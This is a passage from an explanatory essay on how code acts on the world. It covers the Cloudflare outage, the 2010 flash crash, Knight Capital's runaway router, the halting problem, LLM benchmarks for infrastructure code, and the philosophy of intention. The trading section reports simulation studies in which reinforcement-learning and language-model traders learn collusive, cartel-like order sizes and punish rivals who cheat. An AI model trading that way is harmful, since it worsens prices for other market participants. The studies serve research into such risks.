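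The gradual rollout of the new permissions, normally a precaution, made the fault harder to find. The job ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when its query ran on a part of the database cluster that already had the change, so each run could restore the network or bring it down again. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, especially after the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down by coincidence. They weren't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, about two hours after the first errors.

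Restoring an earlier version of the job's code would have achieved nothing, because the code hadn't changed. The engineers stopped the job, put an old copy of the file into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the software. If they had replaced the file but left the job running, it could have sent out another bad file within five minutes. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

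This rollback worked because the damaged thing was a file and Cloudflare had a good copy of it. It didn't recover the requests that had failed over the previous three hours. Cloudflare sent the feature file everywhere quickly, as CrowdStrike did with its channel files, because attackers change their methods quickly. Cloudflare has since said it will check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input, and add more switches for turning features off across the whole network.

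## How does a trading program change the market it responds to?

A trading program's own orders move the prices it responds to. It reads a price, sends an order, and then reads a new price that is partly the result of that order. By contrast, the invoices stay the same while a program that pays suppliers works through them.

A trading program can lower the price by selling, because only so many people are willing to buy at any given price. A small sale goes to whoever is offering the most, but a large sale uses up the best offers, so the program has to accept lower ones. Other buyers may also notice the sale and lower their offers.

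*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) uses a standard model of this effect, the Almgren–Chriss model. Put into dollars and shares, the paper's version gives a trader ten periods to sell 100 shares, starting from a price of $10. Each share sold lowers the price by 0.2 cents in that period and by 0.1 cents in every later period. A lone trader who sells everything at once gets $9.80 a share, a total of $20 less than at the starting price. Selling ten shares in each period brings in $9.98 a share at first and $9.89 by the end, which reduces the shortfall to $6.50.

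A program that splits up large orders needs some model of its own effects on the market, as Lehman said of E-programs in general. If the model is wrong, the program may respond to those effects as if they were market news.

### The flash crash, May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official joint report by the markets' two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the fund was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program was designed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous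 minute, "without regard to price or time".

On most days this rule is sensible, because a busy market can usually absorb larger sales. But the program's own sales are part of the volume it measures. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of that, or 900. A minute later it counts those 900 as well, so it sells 981, and its sales soon settle at about 989 a minute.

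That much is harmless, but many buyers in this market are intermediaries who aim to sell again within minutes or seconds, and each resale also counts as volume. If every contract the program sells changes hands five times within the minute, its sales settle at about 1,640 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the program sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts.

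Those figures are invented, but the real intermediaries that day also had little room to hold what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade, found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold 35,000 in about 13 minutes, an average of 2,700 a minute. If that was 9% of the volume, the whole market was trading some 30,000 contracts a minute. By 2:45 the market was busy, but the buy orders waiting to be filled had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

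Nothing in the program would make it stop. At 2:45:28, separate software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of pending orders could push the price too far. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. The price then steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been.

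Individual shares briefly did worse. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The selling included many stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level. A stop-loss order is about the simplest trading program there is, and its sale in a falling market can push the price low enough to trigger the next one.

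The joint report describes a market that was already volatile and short of buyers, so the whole crash can't be blamed on one program. Kirilenko and colleagues list several studies that disagree about the details. One found abnormal patterns in the orders hours before the crash. The data company Nanex argues that the fund never sent orders designed to trade immediately against waiting buyers, but another study found that half of its orders were of that kind.

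### A limit on outgoing orders

Six months later, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers, the firms that can send orders directly to an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers' programs send orders under the broker's name without checks, a practice known as naked access.

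The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a person looking at any one of them would see nothing odd.

The rule therefore requires limits on totals as well as on single orders. The broker's system must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The system must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. The broker must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply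 with the rule.

The checks don't involve reading the trading program's code, so they treat an order the same way whether it comes from a clever strategy, a bug or somebody who typed an extra zero.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account.

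Knight's router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled them. It once had a feature called Power Peg that did this in a particular way. A simplified version, which is not Knight's actual code, would look like this:

```python
filled = 0
while filled < parent.quantity:
    shares = send_child_order(parent)
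    filled = filled + shares
```

The first line sets a counter to zero. The second repeats the lines below it while the counter is less than the number of shares the customer wanted. The third sends a child order, and the fourth adds the shares it obtained to the counter.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting earlier in the router's code, which amounts to removing the fourth line here. Without that line, the counter stays at zero and the loop never ends. They didn't retest Power Peg, which was understandable since nobody used it.

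In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a service for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange planned to launch on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. Installing the code in stages didn't reveal it either, presumably because the orders that would set the flag weren't due until the launch.

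Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which began sending child orders and couldn't detect when to stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router.

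In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions, or completed trades, nearly 19,000 for each order. By then Knight had bought $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold, and had sold $3.15 billion more of 74 others than it had bought. Its loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, though Knight realised the loss on the positions it was left with.

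The orders also moved the market. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price changes of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other people trading these stocks got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. Unlike the flash crash program, which had counted its own trades as part of the market, Power Peg had stopped counting its own trades.

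Meanwhile, Knight's technology staff were trying to find the cause on the live system. In one attempt, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, and in the old code that flag activated Power Peg, so those seven servers started doing what the eighth had done. The old code had been harmless for years because the orders it received then didn't have the flag set.

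Knight had some controls. One capped the price of an order, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no alerts, didn't display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. If the positions built up at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within the first second.

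Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as the agency's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The main charges concerned missing controls and poor procedures, including those for installing code. The SEC said that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the loss, and it also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have worked even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed.

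It is hard to say who caused this outcome. The people who wrote Power Peg had given it a working counter. The programmers who moved the counter were improving something else, and their new code worked on seven servers. The eighth server failed because it still had the old code.

### Strategies that nobody wrote

A person had written every line of code that ran at Knight. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) contrasts older trading programs, which carry out human decisions, with newer ones that make the decisions themselves. Programmers build many of the newer ones with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to take those that earn more reward.

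Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested what happens when such programs trade against each other. In their simulated market, two programs are given an asset's true value and trade on it, while other traders buy and sell at random. A market maker takes the other side of trades and sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders.

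The two programs would each make more if both bought less. Suppose the asset is worth $24 more than its usual price, and each unit bought raises the price by $1. If the programs compete, each buys 8 units. The price rises by $16, leaving a profit of $8 a unit, or $64 for each program. If they act as a cartel, each buys 6, the price rises by $12, and each makes $72. But if one buys 9 while the other sticks to 6, the price rises by $15, and the one that cheats makes $81 while the other makes only $54. Among people, a cartel usually needs an agreement and some way of punishing cheats.

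The programs had neither to begin with. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much profit every possible order would bring in every situation, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. A situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. With the settings in the paper, this makes a table of 46,500 numbers. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

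```
new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate
             + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)
```

The programs mostly choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and stopped a session only when both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. Sessions lasted between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned more than they would have by competing.

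When two trading programs share a market with little random trading and enough investors who ignore news about the asset's value, the price is a fairly good indicator of how aggressively the other program traded. Both programs then learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price change and aggressively after a large one. If one program takes more than its share, it causes a large price change, and the other's aggressive response keeps the gain from lasting. This works like a threat, although neither program has been told that the other exists.

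When random trading is heavy, the programs trade cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the random traders also happen to buy. The price shoots up, the program makes a big loss, and it lowers its estimate of how profitable that order is. It then rarely tries the order again, so the estimate stays low. If a large order gets lucky, the estimate is too high, but the program keeps repeating the order until the estimate comes down. Because only the low estimates last and large orders are the most exposed to luck, both programs drift towards small orders, and each profits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In their main experiments, changing the amount of random trading was enough to switch from one mechanism to the other, without any change to the code.

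Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and the programs made no agreement. Dou and colleagues define the word by behaviour, and they point out that competition law mostly looks for communication or shared intent, which these programs lack. Brown has a good case, at least about the second mechanism, because two programs that have both mistakenly learned to avoid large orders are hardly conspiring. But people who trade against them face the same poor prices whether or not this counts as collusion.

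Two studies from October 2026 tested whether anything like punishment takes place. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one program to cheat for a single period in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading, but the rival didn't react and cheating was profitable. Programs that learned only from the current period's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even more cautiously. Tran and Yu conclude that the cautious trading came from the flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues had described. When there was less random trading, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

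Researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to trade against copies of itself. In one market, it came to set its order size to exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value. This happened to earn about 1.15 times the competitive profit, roughly what a cartel would make, but the model placed the same orders when it had no rival.

Koulouris and Campajola found real punishment in the selling game described earlier, now with two sellers. If both sell ten shares in every period, each falls $13 short of the starting price. If one sells everything in the first five periods, its shortfall drops to $12 and the other's rises to $15.50. The researchers trained ten pairs of neural networks, which could see the price and their own past sales but not each other's. All ten pairs sold more slowly than competitors would, and so had lower costs. In all 10,000 tests where the researchers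 forced one seller to start too fast, the other sped up and pushed the price down, which cost the first seller more than it had gained.

Price noise in those tests was close to zero, so the results of the two studies are compatible. Programs seem to learn to punish a rival when prices clearly reveal what it did, and real markets are much noisier. All of this evidence comes from simulations with very few traders and doesn't show that programs are colluding on any actual exchange. The simulations aren't far from practice, though. Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real markets, and that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

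In these experiments, the programmers wrote a rule for updating a table, a list of permitted order sizes and an instruction to seek profit. A reviewer could read all of this and find no instruction to collude, because the strategy is in the 46,500 numbers that the program filled in by trading. Unlike Terraform, a Q-learning trader compares its options by their expected results and picks the best. This makes it a planner in a limited sense, since it estimates how profitable the consequences will be but not what they are.

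The Market Access Rule would be little help here. It stops orders that are too large, too many or obviously mistaken, while these programs cause harm by trading less than competitors would. Each one buys 6 units instead of 8, so every order passes the rule's checks.

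## How well can the effects of code be predicted before it runs?

Most programs' effects are easier to predict from the code than a Q-learning trader's. For example, anyone who knows a little Python can see that the clean-up script deletes old accounts. Reviewers rely on such predictions to prevent accidents, and a planner could use them to choose between programs, though the two uses need different levels of accuracy.

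### Questions that no procedure can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can examine any program whatsoever and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. To see why, suppose somebody has written such a procedure and named it `halts`. Someone else can then write this:

```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
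        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` predicts that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` enters an endless loop. If `halts` predicts that `contrary` will run forever, `contrary` skips the loop and stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist.

The same difficulty affects more practical questions. If a program deletes nothing, a deletion command added to its end runs only if the program stops. A procedure that could always determine whether code deletes anything would therefore also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

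These results rule out a method that works for every program, but people and software tools can still analyse many programs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 2,328 programs from a 2025 competition for such tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 on programs that always stop and 0.97 on those that can run forever. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. The models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs whose parts run at the same time. GPT-5 also had to supply a proof whenever it concluded that a program could run forever. When that conclusion was correct, only 41% of the proofs passed an automatic checker.

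### What isn't in the file

The halting problem explains few of the accidents described so far. The clean-up script, for example, has no loops and is easy to analyse.

A file contains only a program's text, but the program's effect also depends on the state of the system when it runs, the timing, and what other people and programs do. The clean-up script went wrong because of the system's state, the AWS outage began with unlucky timing, and the flash crash program's selling speed depended on other traders.

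Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, make a similar point about changes to one part of a larger system. Suppose two companies' systems look identical on a map of which program depends on which, but the same change breaks the billing program at one company and nothing at the other. A forecaster who sees only the map and the change must give the same forecast for both, and so will be wrong about at least one. Even with better reasoning, the forecaster can't avoid this error without more information.

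### From valid text to what the user meant

With infrastructure code, engineers can check a file at several levels, and each level requires knowledge that the one before it doesn't. The customer database from earlier could fail at any of them:

| Level | Example of a failure | What a checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | A closing bracket is missing | The grammar of the language |
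| It validates | The name of a setting is misspelt | Which settings the cloud provider offers |
| It deploys | Another database already has the same name | What exists in the company's account |
| It does what the user meant | The database keeps no backups, and the user wanted them | What the user wanted |
| It is secure | Anyone on the internet can try to connect | Which risks matter to the company |

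Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often AI models write infrastructure templates that deploy successfully. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 scenarios, each with a description from which a model must write a template for AWS's CloudFormation. The researchers checked each template's format and settings, then deployed it in a real AWS test account. The best of six then-current models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote a deployable template on the first attempt 30.2% of the time. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy.

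After each failure, the model received feedback and tried again. Within 25 attempts, every model had produced deployable templates for more than 90% of the scenarios, with help from a cloud engineer who wrote hints after seeing the correct templates. Without the engineer's help, the average after 15 attempts was about 75%.

The templates did much worse on the last two levels. In a sample of 51 scenarios, only 25.2% of templates had all the resources and settings that an expert had listed as necessary. Only 8.4% of deployable templates passed every security check that applied to them. The models passed 75.3% of the individual checks, but a template that faces nine checks with that chance on each will pass them all only about 8% of the time. Repeated attempts probably helped so much with deployment because AWS returns an error message when a template fails to deploy. AWS gives no such feedback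 when a template deploys but isn't what the user wanted.

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks that involve editing existing infrastructure code, which is closer to everyday work. The best models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on a single attempt, with 34%. A second attempt after detailed error messages raised this to 64%, and an older Claude model that could also look up documentation reached 65%. These gains may overstate the models' ability, because the error messages often contained the values that the tests expected. The tests also examined the generated templates without deploying them, so a solution could pass and still be misconfigured or insecure.

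*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026), which included some newer models, found that one model can write a larger share of valid Terraform files than another, yet have a smaller share of those files get through Terraform's plan step. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid files among seven models, at 85.3%, but only 73.1% of those got through. For CodeLlama 13B, a much smaller model, only 25.9% of files were valid, but 93.9% of those got through. In 346 of the 413 plan failures, the file left a required value for somebody else to fill in. Zhang and colleagues had found the same kind of error to be the most common in their study, and they suspect that the models assumed the missing resources already existed in the user's account.

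Vargas and colleagues also ran two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the valid files. When the request didn't mention security, none of Claude Opus 4's 134 files passed Checkov and four passed Trivy. When the request listed the specific checks, 31 (23.1%) passed Checkov and 124 (92.5%) passed Trivy. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Checkov was only 1.4% even with the list. A file fails if it fails a single check, so these figures don't mean that nearly all the files were dangerous. But it is hard to call a file simply "secure" when it passes one scanner and fails the other.

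Researchers' own answers can fail too. IaC-Eval, an earlier Terraform benchmark, includes reference scripts that are supposed to be correct. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues ran them for *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) and found that 89% passed Terraform's setup step but only 59% passed the plan step. The causes included mistakes in the scripts and missing packages. Some of the scripts may have worked when first written, since Terraform and its plug-ins keep changing.

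When Nekrasov and colleagues then gave a model structured information about Terraform's settings, technical success rose to 75.3%, but the match with what users wanted levelled off. Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, found a similar gap when a model had only an application's source code. The model wrote the files to run three applications, and all three worked, one after someone corrected a version number by hand. But it left out the barriers that the developers had put between parts of the network. An application can run without such barriers, so its source code may not show that the developers wanted them.

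### Models that predict execution

Programmers often work through code in their heads to find out what it will do. Meta's Code World Model, which its developers describe in *CWM* (2025), is a language model trained to do something similar. Take this function:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

For the prices 3 and 4, the model should predict that `s` starts at 0 and becomes 3, then 7, and that the function returns 7. Meta trained it on records of more than 120 million Python functions. The records contain the values of each function's local variables after each line runs.

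On a standard test with short functions, the model predicted the variables exactly at 96.9% of steps and got the final result right 88% of the time. When it reasoned in ordinary language instead, it got 94.3% of the results right. Errors are more likely in longer programs, though. If each step had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting 30 steps right in a row would be about 40%.

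In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that the model got every answer right when five operations on numbers or lists were nested, but only 25% right when the operations were on text. Rahmani attributes the errors on text to the way language models divide it into chunks, which can change when a single letter does. On long sequences of commands, the model usually went wrong by miscopying the next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command each time, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps.

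A bigger limitation for predicting effects on the world is that the training records "disregard global variables and external side effects", such as the deletion in the clean-up script. Meta also included three million records of coding agents working on software projects, with the computer's response to each command. In an experiment on smaller models, the line-by-line records raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9% but made no difference to fixing real bugs. Adding the agents' records raised the share of bugs fixed from 18.4% to 22.1%.

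Several 2026 successors predict how a whole environment will respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including the command line, websites and Android phones. *SWE-World* (2026) trains coding agents on predicted results so that they don't have to run every program.

General-purpose models can also make such predictions without special training. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, gave 12 models tests from real Python projects and the code each test would run. GPT-5.5 caught 73.5% of the failing tests and was almost always right when it predicted a failure. No other model caught half, and Meta's caught 21%, because most of them predicted too often that a test would pass. The best predictions of running time and memory use were off by a factor of nearly four on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was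 supervising the experiments, kept predicting that a run would take about 20 minutes, whether it took seven minutes or two hours. Bogomolov and Zharov leave to future work deployment and programs whose parts run simultaneously, where several of the accidents above began.

A model trained on one kind of program can predict the results better than a general-purpose model. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict what a machine learning program will print, including error messages and its final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 programs it hadn't seen, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they tried. Those programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training data, though.

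Su and colleagues come closest to predicting the kind of accident that worries engineers, where a change passes all the tests in its own project but breaks other programs. They trained a model on the results of changes that had passed those tests and might still break other programs. On simulated systems the model hadn't seen, it predicted which programs would break with an F1 score of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for following the map of known dependencies. The map worked better for the dependencies it showed, but the model found more of the failures caused by dependencies missing from the map.

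### Choosing with an unreliable forecast

None of these forecasts is good enough to prevent accidents by itself. Someone who relied on GPT-5.5 in Bogomolov and Zharov's experiment would have missed more than a quarter of the failing tests, and a test is much easier to predict than a production system.

A planner can benefit from forecasts that are often wrong. Suppose it has 100 candidate programs, ten of which would achieve its goal, and a forecaster that approves 60% of the programs that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't. The forecaster approves six good programs and 27 bad ones. If the planner picks one of these 33 at random, it has an 18% chance of success, nearly double the 10% chance it would have if it picked from all 100.

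Ko and colleagues tested an agent that wrote four candidate programs at each step and used a model's predictions of their results to select or combine them. Its average performance was up to 22.1% higher than without the predictions, and it spent less time running programs. Wrong predictions can mislead such a search, so the agent actually ran a program when the model's confidence was low.

In Su and colleagues' experiments, an agent could update another program in advance so that a planned change wouldn't break it. The agent lost 0.05 points for each update and 0.25 for each program left broken, so an update was worthwhile whenever the chance of breakage was above 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. The agent only needed to know whether the chance was above 20%, not its exact value. After training on the results of earlier changes, the agent left an average of 0.36 programs broken per simulated task, down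 from 0.60. In a separate test where the model ranked possible changes, the gap between its choices and the best available change was less than half the gap for choices based on the dependency map.

But forecasts that beat chance on average don't guarantee better choices. Su and colleagues found that forecasts with the same overall accuracy could lead to better or worse decisions, depending on which cases they got wrong. A forecast helps a planner only if it distinguishes between the options the planner has. When real checks took few resources, checking every program that might break could also work better than predicting.

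The experiments cover crashes, test scores and broken programs, and they provide little evidence about how well a model could predict the reactions of customers or markets. But a program's intended effect is often the easiest part to predict. People can tell without a specially trained model that the payment job will send money to suppliers, or that the clean-up script will delete accounts. The effects they fail to predict are mostly ones they didn't want, such as paying the same supplier twice. The difficulty of prediction is therefore a better reason to expect accidents than to doubt that a planner could steer outcomes by choosing what code to write.

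## Does a programmer make a thing or perform an action?

A programmer who knows that a script will delete a column can still argue, "I only wrote the script. The database deleted the column." This is the bounded-domain claim applied to a human author. Philosophers were debating versions of it long before database migrations existed.

### Making and doing

The view that programmers only make things can draw on Aristotle's distinction between making and acting in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "while making has an end other than itself, action cannot". A builder works for the sake of the house, which remains after the work is done. Someone who acts fairly does it for the sake of acting fairly, and there is no separate product.

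Programming resembles building because the text outlasts the work and colleagues can judge it without knowing the author. Aristotle's distinction between making and acting also counts outcomes, not just artifacts, as things made. He treats medicine as an art whose product is health, a state of the patient. By that standard, a programmer whose migration empties a database column has also made something, a changed database. Aristotle adds that people always make things for a further end, which fits this case, since it would be strange to want a migration for its own sake.

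Aristotle thinks that in a craft, a person who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who makes it by accident, but that in practical wisdom, which concerns action, the person who does it on purpose is worse. A teacher who deliberately writes an endless loop to show a class is a better programmer than a student who writes one by accident. But a programmer who deliberately destroys a shop's 50 million phone numbers has behaved worse than one who does so by accident. People judge programmers in both ways, sometimes for the same script, so they evidently don't think of programming only as a craft.

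### One action, several descriptions

Aristotle held that nothing is both making and acting. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) gives a reason to doubt that anyone has to choose between the two. She imagines a man pumping water into the cistern of a house, knowing that somebody has poisoned the source. The people in the house lead a state that is exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes that better people will replace them.

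In Anscombe's example, a man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water, refilling the cistern, poisoning the household and making the pump click rhythmically. University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, which reprints the passage, stresses that these are descriptions of a single action, not separate actions. The action is intentional under some descriptions but not others. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus intentionally struck a person and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

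Anscombe's test is to ask "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that requests a reason. If the man truthfully answers that he didn't know he was doing it, the action isn't intentional under that description. The same test works for the programmer who removed the `phone` column to tidy up a table:

| Description | Answer to "Why are you doing that?" | Intentional? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing keys | "I'm writing a migration." | Yes |
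| Writing a migration | "I'm deleting the phone column." | Yes |
| Deleting the phone column | "The website doesn't show phone numbers any more." | Yes |
| Making the keyboard click | "I hadn't noticed." | No |
| Stopping the couriers' labels | "I didn't know I was." | No |

In the first two rows, each answer gives the next description. The programmer writes the migration in order to delete the column, and if the migration runs, there is no separate job of deleting it afterwards. "I was only writing a file" may then be true, but it is no better an excuse than "I was only moving my arm".

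Anscombe considers a similar excuse. A man pumping poisoned water into a house says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. That gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her test he may not be poisoning the household intentionally. But she then asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by announcing them. A programmer who says "I was only doing the task on my list" has a weaker excuse than the man, because the task was to delete the column.

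The timing is also puzzling, since nobody is ill yet while the man pumps. In "Agency" (1971), Donald Davidson discusses a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Davidson argues that she has nothing left to do once she has moved her hand. That movement was the killing, even though nobody could describe it as one until the king died. Similarly, a programmer who schedules a migration on Friday to delete a column on Sunday night has finished on Friday. If the migration runs, the programmer's work on Friday was the deletion of the column, but if a colleague cancels it on Saturday, the programmer wrote a file without deleting anything.

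The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this stretching of descriptions the accordion effect. If someone lights up a room by moving a finger to flip a switch, we can describe the action as moving a finger, flipping the switch or lighting up the room. The action doesn't have to be intentional under the wider descriptions. In an example from *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009), a person intentionally flips a switch and thereby unintentionally alerts a burglar. Davidson thought that an event is somebody's action as long as it is intentional under at least one description. If I pour away a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, I have still poured away the coffee. So the programmer did stop the couriers' labels, although not intentionally.

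Davidson's line "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature," quoted in *Action and Trying*, seems to favour the bounded-domain claim. But if it means that the deletion wasn't the programmer's action, then making the file wasn't either, because the programmer only moved some fingers and the keyboard, operating system and disk did the rest. *Action and Trying* considers whether to narrow action even further, from moving the body to trying to move it, since a paralysed person can try to move an arm and fail. An excerpt on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) instead treats hammering, skiing and writing as activities that extend beyond the body, not as bodily movements plus their effects. That view fits someone typing commands into a live database better than it fits the author of a forgotten nightly job.

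These views disagree about where an action ends, but none of them gives a reason for it to end exactly at the program text.

### Two authors of the same script

Suppose two programmers, Priya and Tom, each write that same migration, character for character. Unlike the programmer in the table, both believe that the couriers' label program reads the `phone` column, so they expect the program to stop working. Priya wants to delete personal data that she thinks the shop no longer needs. Tom wants the labels to fail because he hopes the shop will then buy his brother's delivery software.

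Philosophers often illustrate this difference with two bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits the popular version to Michael Bratman, who built on work by Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. Terror Bomber kills children to break the enemy's morale. Strategic Bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing the explosion will kill the same number of children nearby. Both foresee the deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them.

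Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains the difference by the way an intended effect shapes a person's further planning. Tom, unlike Priya, has to work out how to make the labels fail, which includes checking whether the label program could get the numbers from anywhere else.

Intending an effect also rules out plans that would prevent it. If a colleague offers on Monday to give the label program a different source of phone numbers, Priya can happily accept, but Tom has to make up a reason to refuse.

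Finally, someone who intends an effect adjusts what they do to bring it about. On Tuesday the column disappears, but the labels keep printing because the label program has its own copy of the numbers, which Tom's check missed. Priya is relieved, and Tom starts looking for the copy.

So Tom intends the labels to fail and Priya merely foresees it, but both intend to delete the column. They both had to find out its name, would reject a plan that kept it, and would try again if the command failed. It is hard to see how programmers could merely foresee what they wrote their code to do, as they can with its side effects. In AI safety terms, both programmers are steering the state of the database, and Tom is also steering the couriers.

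A reviewer with only the script couldn't tell Priya from Tom. Their responses to the colleague's offer and to the labels that keep printing are the evidence that distinguishes them.

Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the bomber story leaves out too much about what the pilots believe. If they agree about what would win the war, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children at all. Perhaps he is worse because of that unwarranted choice, not because of the general difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it. The same could be true of Tom, whose motive is shabby whatever one thinks about intentions. This is a good objection to using such cases to prove that foreseen harm is less wrong, but it matters less here because Bratman's tests can still identify what an author is working towards.

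Priya isn't blameless either, because she could have warned the couriers. Anscombe accepted that killing innocent people as a foreseen effect of war isn't always murder, but added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". Deleting phone numbers is far less serious, but an author who expects harm and makes no effort to prevent it still bears some responsibility, even if she doesn't intend it.

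### The toolmaker's defence

The main objection is that a toolmaker doesn't do what somebody else later does with the tool. If a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife, the customer did the stabbing, even if the manufacturer knew that a few of its knives would be used to stab people. Perhaps a programmer likewise makes a tool, and whoever runs the code does the deleting.

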